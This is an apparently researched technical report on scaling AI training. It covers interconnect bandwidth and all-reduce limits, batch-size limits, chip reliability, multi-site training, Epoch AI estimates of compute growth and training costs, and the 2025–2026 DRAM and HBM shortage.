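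In Nvidia's DGX H100 server, each of the eight GPUs can exchange data with the others at 450 GB/s, according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026). The server's connection to other servers runs at only 400 GB/s in total, or 50 GB/s per GPU. If each server holds one copy of Llama 3 70B, with the optimiser state spread over the cluster as in ZeRO, the gradients take up 140 GB at 16 bits. Combining them across servers with an all-reduce then takes 2 × 140 GB ÷ 400 GB/s, or 0.7 seconds.

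Adding servers speeds up the arithmetic but not the all-reduce. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a batch of 4 million tokens takes 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table is based on each H100 achieving 400 trillion FLOP/s, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, and leaves out all communication except the all-reduce. The chips can start the all-reduce during the backward pass, because the gradients of the last layers are ready early, but the next forward pass has to wait for the new weights.

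| H100s | Forward pass | Backward pass | All-reduce | Whole step | Share of the step spent calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.40 s | 2.80 s | 0.7 s | 4.20 s | 100% |
| 4,000 | 0.35 s | 0.70 s | 0.7 s | 1.05 s | 100% |
| 8,000 | 0.18 s | 0.35 s | 0.7 s | 0.88 s | 60% |
| 16,000 | 0.09 s | 0.18 s | 0.7 s | 0.79 s | 33% |

With up to 4,000 GPUs, the all-reduce adds no time to the training step because it runs entirely during the backward pass. Quadrupling the cluster to 16,000 GPUs shortens the step by only a quarter.

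The limit of 4,000 depends on how many tokens each copy processes, not on the size of the model, since a model ten times as large takes ten times as long for both the arithmetic and the all-reduce. Communication adds no time as long as the number of tokens per copy exceeds the copy's speed in FLOP/s divided by its link speed in bytes per second, which here is 3.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹), or 8,000 tokens per server. A batch of 4 million tokens is enough for 500 such servers.

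### Why the batch can't grow forever

A developer can use more chips by training on larger batches, but a larger batch only gives a more accurate estimate of which way to adjust the weights, and beyond some size the extra accuracy helps little. DeepSeek trained its V2 model on batches of about 40 million tokens. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a batch of that size would keep roughly 47,000 of Google's TPU v5p chips busy.

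Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a 2018 conjecture by McCandlish and colleagues. Under this conjecture, a step with batch size *b* makes 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*b*) as much progress as a step with an infinitely large batch, where *c* is the critical batch size. The fraction is one half at *b* = *c* and two thirds at twice that batch size, so doubling the batch gives a third more progress per step for twice the arithmetic. The critical batch size grows slowly as the model improves. On one line of reasoning, it rises with the sixth root of training compute, so it would be only about three times as large for a run with a thousand times the compute.

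Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this and the communication costs to calculate how large a three-month run could get with 2024 hardware. Utilisation would start to fall above about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time. At the growth rate of the time, runs would reach that size in about three years. The fastest links already on sale would move that point to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At 10³¹ FLOP the run would become impossible, because signals take time to travel and the training steps have to happen one after another. These figures come from a simulation of a simplified network, with optimistic assumptions such as a perfectly even distribution of tokens among experts. The limits would also move if developers found a way to train with much larger batches, or with wider networks with fewer layers.

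### Links inside a server and a rack

Nvidia's NVLink connects GPUs directly, and a switch chip lets every GPU in the group reach all the others at full speed. Tensor parallelism depends on these fast links. In the example with 4,000 H100s, each GPU receives about 37 GB of activations per step from the others in its server. This transfer takes 0.08 seconds over NVLink but would take 0.7 seconds over the network between servers.

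NVLink bandwidth per GPU, counting both directions, rose from 160 GB/s on the P100 of 2016 to 900 GB/s on the H100 and 1.8 TB/s on Blackwell. Rubin reaches 3.6 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Nvidia also increased the number of GPUs that NVLink joins, from eight in a DGX H100 to 72 in the GB200 NVL72, a rack it announced in March 2024. The rack's GPUs exchange data over more than 5,000 copper cables, with a combined bandwidth of 130 TB/s (NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*). Vera Rubin doubles that to 260 TB/s.

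A larger NVLink group lets more GPUs share a batch. Outside the rack, a Rubin GPU has 200 GB/s in each direction, one ninth of its NVLink speed, and the H100 has the same ratio. Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic and its outside link are both about four times as fast as the H100's, so a copy of the model still needs 8,000 tokens for its arithmetic to last as long as the all-reduce. But a copy can now occupy a rack of 72 GPUs instead of a server of eight, which raises the limit for a 4-million-token batch from 4,000 GPUs to 36,000. The practical limit would be lower because, with so few tokens per GPU, exchanging activations inside the rack would take about 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.03 for the arithmetic.

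Nvidia keeps the group inside one rack because copper cables only work over short distances. Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that* puts the limit at about 2.5 metres, even with special effort. Longer links need extra chips to restore the signal, and those chips use more energy. NVLink already uses about 4 picojoules per bit, or 58 watts for each Blackwell GPU at full speed.

Packing the GPUs so closely has raised the power a rack draws many times over. A rack of five DGX-1 servers in 2016 held 40 GPUs, which drew at most 12 kilowatts. The 72 GPUs of a Blackwell rack can draw 72 kilowatts, before counting CPUs and switches, and need liquid cooling. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts for every 72, including power for the rest of the site. Other numbers in circulation are unreliable, and the cloud company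 Spheron lists "166 kW rack" among the Rubin figures that people should stop repeating.

### TPU pods and the networks between racks

Google links each TPU in a pod directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, without a central switch. The links at each edge wrap around to the opposite side, a layout called a torus. Neighbours can exchange data very quickly, which suits most training. A message to a distant chip must pass through many others, taking up to 16 hops in a pod of 8 × 8 × 16 chips. In the TPU 8i, its inference chip, Google replaced the torus with a layout that needs at most seven hops, because mixture-of-experts models send tokens between chips throughout the network.

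Optical circuit switches join the racks of a pod by redirecting beams of light between fibres. Operators can use them to divide a pod into smaller computers of almost any shape. A TPU 8t pod fills 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

Clusters connect racks or pods through ordinary networks, InfiniBand or Ethernet, with several layers of switches. Nvidia's reference design for the H100 groups 256 GPUs under one layer and 1,024 under the next, and larger clusters repeat the pattern. For Rubin GPUs, the cloud provider Lambda quotes clusters of up to 41,000 on InfiniBand and 128,000 on Ethernet. Some switches can add up the gradients passing through them, which roughly halves the data each GPU receives in an all-reduce.

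Google built a network called Virgo for the TPU 8t. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, it links over 134,000 chips, or 14 pods, and can carry a total of 47 petabits per second between any two halves of the network. They also say Google's software supports spreading a single training job over more than a million TPUs, but they give no utilisation figure.

Links between pods can be much slower than links inside them. Each TPU v5p has only about 6 GB/s of bandwidth to other pods, so a pod must process at least 71,000 tokens per step to keep the all-reduce, which sums gradients across pods, from slowing training. Two pods of 8,960 chips sharing a batch of 2 million tokens would process 1 million each, well above that minimum.

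### When chips fail

Every chip in an all-reduce has to wait for the slowest one, so one broken GPU can stop the whole run. Suppose each GPU, together with its share of the cables, memory and power supplies, causes a stop once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A job on 16,000 GPUs would stop about every three hours, and a job on 100,000 GPUs every half hour.

Developers protect a run by regularly saving checkpoints of its weights and optimiser state to storage. After a failure they replace the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a 10-minute restart, the 16,000-GPU job would lose about an eighth of its time, assuming saving takes no time. With the same settings, the 100,000-GPU job would lose more than half, so larger clusters need much faster saving and recovery.

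Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 H100s, and the run was interrupted hundreds of times. Two years later, Google designed the TPU 8t on the assumption that chips will be unreliable. ServeTheHome reports that the pod's optical switches can cut out a failed chip and bring in a spare, after which the job resumes from its checkpoint. The chips also test themselves for faulty parts during idle cycles. Wear on a chip roughly doubles with every 10 to 15°C of extra temperature, so cooling also affects reliability. According to NAND Research, Google's target for goodput, the share of time in which a cluster does useful training work, is 97%, which would mean losing just under three days on a 90-day run. Even a cluster with perfect goodput can have low utilisation, running far below its peak speed.

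### Training across several sites

A developer may not find enough electricity in one place. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, expect power to be the main limit on single clusters and suggest that companies will increasingly spread training runs over several locations. Google already has groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 500 megawatts for AI at the Columbus sites.

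Distance rules out some methods of dividing the work. Light in an optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. Tensor parallelism needs about four exchanges per layer, so over that distance an 80-layer model would spend 1.6 seconds of every step waiting for signals. Data parallelism needs only one exchange of gradients per step, so a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. Suppose two sites with 100,000 H100s each together train a model with 1 trillion active parameters, splitting each batch of 4 million tokens between them. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, each site finishes its arithmetic in 0.3 seconds, of which the backward pass takes 0.2. In that 0.2 seconds, the sites must send each other 2 TB of gradients, which requires a link of 80 terabits per second in each direction. That is about one six-hundredth of Virgo's capacity,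 but the link has to run between cities. With a link a tenth as fast, each step would take 2.1 seconds, and the chips would be calculating only 14% of the time.

Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site update its own copy of the weights several times before the sites average them. Averaging every tenth step cuts the data sent tenfold. But the copies drift apart between averages, and each site trains on only half of the batch, so the run may need more arithmetic to reach the same loss. A larger batch also leaves more time to exchange data while the chips compute, but above the critical batch size the extra arithmetic does little to speed up learning.

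### How large clusters have become

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit peak performance | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
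| Performance per watt | 1.34× |

The result is sensitive to the starting point. The fastest system at the start of 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s, and in March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Peak speed grew 57-fold between the two, or only about 1.9 times a year. Summit was far above the trend line, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that including pre-2019 systems would probably lower the growth in chip numbers. They also estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google's TPUs are poorly represented because the company says little about them.

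Growth has been faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in electrical power. The table shows some of the record holders in H100-equivalents. The latest figure and the plan for Hyperion come from Epoch AI's trends page of November 2026.

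| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

If Hyperion opens on schedule, the record will double in about 11 months from November 2026. At the earlier pace, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028.

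The order is different when the data centers are ranked by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, and Colossus 2 second, with 946. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order of the top two could therefore easily be wrong.

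The largest data centre may not be the largest computer. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and owners can divide a site among many customers and jobs. Epoch AI's records therefore give a rough upper limit on the size of a training run at a single site.

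## How fast training compute has grown, and why

Few developers publish how much compute a training run used, so researchers estimate it. By current estimates, training compute rose about a billionfold from AlexNet in 2012 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, or about fivefold a year. Published growth rates range from about threefold to more than tenfold a year, mostly because researchers picked different models and dates.

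### Two ways to estimate a run

When a paper describes the network and its training data, a researcher can count the operations, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. When it describes only the hardware, the researcher works from the machines instead:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, calculates the training compute of the original transformer, which Google built for translation in 2017. The forward pass takes about 310 million FLOP per token and the backward pass twice as much, for a total of 930 million. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps on about 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, which gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, more than a third too high, because it counts parameters that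 need no arithmetic. By Epoch AI's count, about 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in tables that convert words into lists of numbers, and the model only looks up rows in them. In a model as large as GPT-3, such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters.

The second example is Image GPT, an image generator for which OpenAI reported only that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one V100 running for 2,500 days. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the 16-bit precision behind the peak speed. It puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50%, so that assumption alone could make the total too low by a factor of 1.7. Unknown precision can matter more, and leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the estimate for MedBERT, a model trained on medical records.

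OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 post that started this line of research, applied both methods to several systems.

| System | Counting operations (FLOP) | Chips × time × utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| VGG, image recognition, 2014 | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Seq2Seq, translation, 2014 | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Deep Speech 2, speech recognition, 2015 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
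| Neural architecture search, 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

The two columns never differ by more than a factor of 1.5, within OpenAI's target of a factor of 2 to 3. But a mistake about what the developer did can affect both methods. Epoch AI lists Seq2Seq at 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven times either of OpenAI's figures.

Training compute is harder to estimate for closed models. Epoch AI labels each estimate by its likely error. It expects that 90% of the time the true value will be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. Its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, that label gives a range from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's.

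When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI may infer the training compute from the model's test scores. For each of many tests, it fits a curve of score against training compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve matches the model's score. Epoch AI flags these estimates because using them as evidence that compute predicts test scores would be circular.

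Random errors of this size do little harm to a trend that covers a billionfold rise, but a change in assumptions over time does more. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed a GPU utilisation of 10%, while Epoch now considers 30 to 50% typical. If old estimates still used 10% and new ones used 40%, the series would show a false fourfold rise. Spread over 12 years, that would add about 12% a year to the growth rate.

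### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI collected data on about 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program Google's DeepMind published in October 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, it would have risen about sixfold. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run doubling in the number of transistors on a chip.

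Faster chips explained part of the growth in training compute, but OpenAI attributed most of it to developers paying for more chips and using them at once. Between 2012 and 2014, most large training runs used one to eight GPUs. By 2016 researchers were using 10 to 100, and larger batches and faster links between chips then let them use more. The hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost only a few million dollars, so developers had room to spend more, and OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

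Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately after AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, a training run would have used about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020. GPT-3, the largest model at that date, used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/250 as much. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and argued that growth had stalled.

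The growth estimate depends heavily on how AlphaGo Zero's compute is counted. Multiplying AlexNet's compute by 300,000 gives about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. The program learned by playing against itself, and most of its compute went into those games, so the newer figure probably leaves them out. By that figure, compute rose only 1,400-fold between the two systems, doubling every 5.8 months. Both figures are valid because they count different things, but a trend that mixed the two methods would be wrong.

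### Three eras

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gathered data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They chose papers that had advanced the state of the art and were also influential, for example through more than 1,000 citations. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date, whose slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

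| Period | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |

The third row shows a new trend proposed by Sevilla and colleagues. They argued that in late 2015 a few large companies began to train flagship systems, starting with AlphaGo, that took around 100 times as much compute as other notable models. They treated these systems as a separate trend, in which compute grew more slowly than it did for other models.

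To find out why OpenAI's trend was so much faster, they fitted a trend to their own data for OpenAI's period. From AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor of December 2017, the doubling time was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. From AlphaZero to early 2022 it was 4.5 months, but for the whole period it was 5.7 months, slower than in either half. This can happen because the two fitted lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts about twenty times lower, probably because DeepMind's Go programs had pulled up the end of the first. A single line through all the data is flatter than both because it has to span that drop.

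Either one trend had slowed after 2017, or a second trend had split off and OpenAI had combined the two. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, partly because large companies had started to spend far more on a few projects.

The case for a separate large-scale trend was never strong, as the researchers partly admitted. They first picked the large-scale models by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice. A looser threshold raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32 but changed their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the estimated growth rate does not depend much on the threshold. It is less clear that there were two trends at all. The fitted large-scale line starts at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2015. Epoch AI now estimates that AlphaGo Fan, the first AlphaGo, used 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of that and barely more than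 a language model called SNM-skip had used ten months before. With those figures, the sudden jump in 2015 mostly disappears.

### How the choice of models changes the slope

The dataset behind the 2022 paper grew into Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models. It classes a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, has many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than a million dollars to develop. It classes a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

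Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI fitted growth rates to several subsets. The last column converts them to doubling times.

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to mid-2020 | 3.2× (2.7 to 3.8) | 7.2 months |
| Notable | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1× (3.7 to 4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Frontier | 2010 to mid-2020 | 6.9× (5.9 to 8.0) | 4.3 months |
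| Frontier | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3× (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2× (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Frontier, with both | 2018 to 2024 | 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | mid-2017 to 2024 | 9.5× (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | 5.2 months |

Over five years, the slowest of the four frontier rates gives 390-fold growth and the fastest gives 16,000-fold. The rates of 3.3 and 4.2 times a year differ only in whether a set of dozens of systems includes two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but their five-year totals differ by more than a factor of three. Including the two programs makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, because they used far more compute than everything else from 2017.

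The estimated growth rate also depends on the start date. Frontier models grew faster before about 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of them. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. Language models followed a similar pattern a couple of years later. They started small, and their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year while they caught up with the largest models in other fields. Around the time of GPT-3, growth for the largest language models slowed to about 5-fold a year, so extrapolating the earlier rate would have overestimated later growth.

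Notable models also vary widely in training compute. For 2023, Epoch AI's list ranges from PeptideBERT, a biology model trained with 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained with 5 × 10²⁵, about a billion times as much. The trend for this group therefore describes the typical influential paper better than it describes the largest runs.

Epoch AI settled on a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year and tested it against past models. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold annual growth predicts a largest training run of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by that December. Fivefold growth predicts 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in those months, are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Both models were in the data used to estimate the growth rates, which weakens the test. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between growth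 rates of 3.2 and 6.9 times a year.

By the same calculation, record training compute grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The latest figures are close to these. For notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives a headline rate of 4.4× a year. The regression beneath the chart, on 428 models, gives 4.7× (4.3 to 5.2), so the headline is probably from an earlier version of the data. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's November 2026 trends page gives 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. That trend uses the five largest language models at any time. It is steeper than the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 partly because GPT-3 was an unusually large starting point, nearly three times the size of the next-largest language model.

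### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

According to the hardware formula, training compute can grow only if developers use more chips, run them for longer, switch to faster ones or use more of their available speed. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three factors for frontier models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of the growth |
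|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50 to 1.91) | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the factors multiply. Together, the first and third factors increase the computing power used in a training run by 2.4× a year, close to the 2.5× that Pilz and colleagues found for the leading AI supercomputers.

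The three growth rates multiply to 3.6× a year, but measured training compute for the same group grew 4.2× a year. Most of the gap comes from missing data. Some developers publish the number of chips but not the training time, or the reverse, so each of the three trends covers a different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the three numbers model by model, using only models for which it had all three, the product grew 4.3× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.2×.

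Utilisation may have added a little to the growth. It rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with a figure for it, but Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because the sample was so small. The remaining difference from the 5× headline exists because that figure describes the five largest language models since 2020, while the breakdown covers the ten largest models of any kind since 2018.

Estimates of how fast training runs are getting longer also vary. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives about 1.4× a year for frontier models, while another estimate gives 1.2× for notable models in general. At 1.4× a year, the longest runs would last a full year by about 2029, which implies they would last five or six months at the end of 2026.

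Epoch AI doubts that training runs will get much longer than a year. Chips and training methods improve during a long run, so a competitor who starts later with better ones can finish first. In the most aggressive scenario Epoch AI has modelled, training for more than six months makes no sense. If training runs had stayed the same length since 2020, training compute would have grown 3.2× a year instead of 4.8×. Developers can make up for the lost growth by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

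### What the runs cost

Training compute has grown faster than its price has fallen, so training runs have become more expensive. Using data on 41 frontier models, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of a run grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9).

A developer that buys chips can use them again after a run, so charging the run for the full purchase price would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues charge it for the value the hardware loses while the run lasts. The calculation has four steps:

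- They find the price of a GPU and multiply it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server, then by 1.23 for the network between servers. A $10,000 GPU costs about $20,000 installed.
- They reduce this by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 28%, for each year between the chip's release and the start of training, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar.
- They multiply the remaining value by 0.32 (the same rate of loss, as a continuous yearly rate) and by the length of the run in years.
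- They add the cost of electricity, from the chips' power draw, the overhead of the building and the local price.

Suppose a cluster cost $800 million, its value falls at a continuous rate of 32% a year, and a three-month training run starts two years after its chips came out. By then the hardware is worth about $420 million, and the run uses up 0.25 × 0.32 of that, or $34 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy and its training run cost $40 million, including energy. The purchase price is the relevant figure for judging who can afford to compete.

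On average, the chips made up 44% of the cost of a training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

As a check, Cottier and colleagues also multiplied the chip-hours of each run by a cloud company's rental price for the chips. The resulting costs were about twice as high, since large developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals, but they grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5× a year. The data are weakest for TPUs, which Google doesn't sell, so the researchers took a midpoint between an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. For the fourth-generation TPU, those figures were $2,203 and $12,119. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew 3.0× a year.

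Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that training cost grew 3.1× (0.49 orders of magnitude) a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, and Epoch's November 2026 trends page gives 3.5×. The page gives no method or dates for that figure, but it agrees with Epoch's other trends. If compute grows 5× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49×, cost grows about 3.4×. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run at the start of 2027 would cost $1.1 billion at 2.4× a year and $4.7 billion at 3.5×.

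Neither number includes staff pay. Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff pay, including shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B.

### Runs and experiments without an estimate

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI listed it as the largest known run in July 2026, a year after its release. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, and some developer may well have trained a model that large. Most closed models released in 2026 have no compute estimate, so the 5× trend is weak evidence of whether growth has sped up or slowed since mid-2025.

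The model trained with the most compute is also no longer reliably the best. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and judged that year that GPT-5 had probably taken less. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could get a better model more cheaply by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by pre-training a bigger one.

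The compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to estimate. DeepSeek made its R1 model, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to V3. Epoch AI lists V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴, so the added training was about 15% of R1's total. Developers have since put much more compute into this stage. Much of it goes into generating answers, just as most of AlphaGo Zero's went into playing games, and developers rarely report how many answers they generated. An estimate that leaves out the compute for generating answers could be far too low.

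Nearly all the published figures cover only the final training run. Before that run, developers test designs on smaller models, abandon some runs and repeat others. Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, based on what was known about GPT-3 and the open models OPT-175B and BLOOM. Counting experiments raised their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million.

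For a whole company the share is larger still, because many experiments never lead to a product. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on R&D and $2 billion on inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. A company can therefore multiply its R&D compute without any of its models moving up the list of largest training runs.

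## What limits the supply of compute

Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if suppliers can provide enough chips, memory, electricity and buildings, and investors pay for them. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* ranked electricity as the limit developers would probably hit first, with chip production second. By the end of 2026, the worst shortage was in memory.

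### Why HBM takes wafers from ordinary memory

Memory makers print DRAM on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they then cut into dies. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) point out in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that the same production lines make both the ordinary DRAM in servers and PCs and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside an AI processor. HBM takes more wafer area per bit, because its dies are larger and some stacks fail during assembly. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, publishes estimates for the three largest makers on DRAMeXchange, its memory market site. The last column is calculated from the other two.

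| End of | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafers per bit, HBM against ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5× |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9× |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9× |

A memory maker that switches a wafer from ordinary DRAM to HBM gives up nearly three bits of ordinary DRAM for each bit of HBM it gains. With the same number of wafers and the same manufacturing process, HBM's growth from 22% to 30% of wafers would cut ordinary DRAM output by a tenth.

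AI data centres also need a lot of ordinary memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a projection that they will consume about 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026. If that share is measured in bits, HBM is only a small part of it, and most of the rest is memory for the servers' CPUs. AI agents add to this demand because they run programs and use other software while they work. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), server designs are moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one CPU per GPU.

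### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The memory shortage began in the second half of 2025, when cloud companies installed more AI servers than suppliers had expected and started buying memory for the following two years. TrendForce (2025) reported that HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as DDR5 server memory, and expected it to cost only one to two times as much by the end of 2026. HBM prices are mostly fixed for a year at a time, while DDR5 prices rose every quarter. By early 2026 a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of DDR5, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026), and some suppliers had already moved capacity back to DDR5. Buyers of AI chips therefore have to outbid buyers of ordinary memory, and TrendForce expected HBM4 prices to rise steeply in 2027.

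The table shows TrendForce's figures for quarterly rises in DRAM contract prices. The figure for early 2026 comes from TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, those for the next two quarters from ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), and the forecasts for 2027 from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

| Quarter | Rise on the previous quarter |
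|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | 93 to 98% |
| April to June 2026 | about 80% |
| July to September 2026 | about 40% |
| October to December 2026 | 10 to 15% |
| January to March 2027 (forecast) | 5 to 10% |
| April to June 2027 (forecast) | 3 to 8% |
| Each later quarter of 2027 (forecast) | 0 to 5% |

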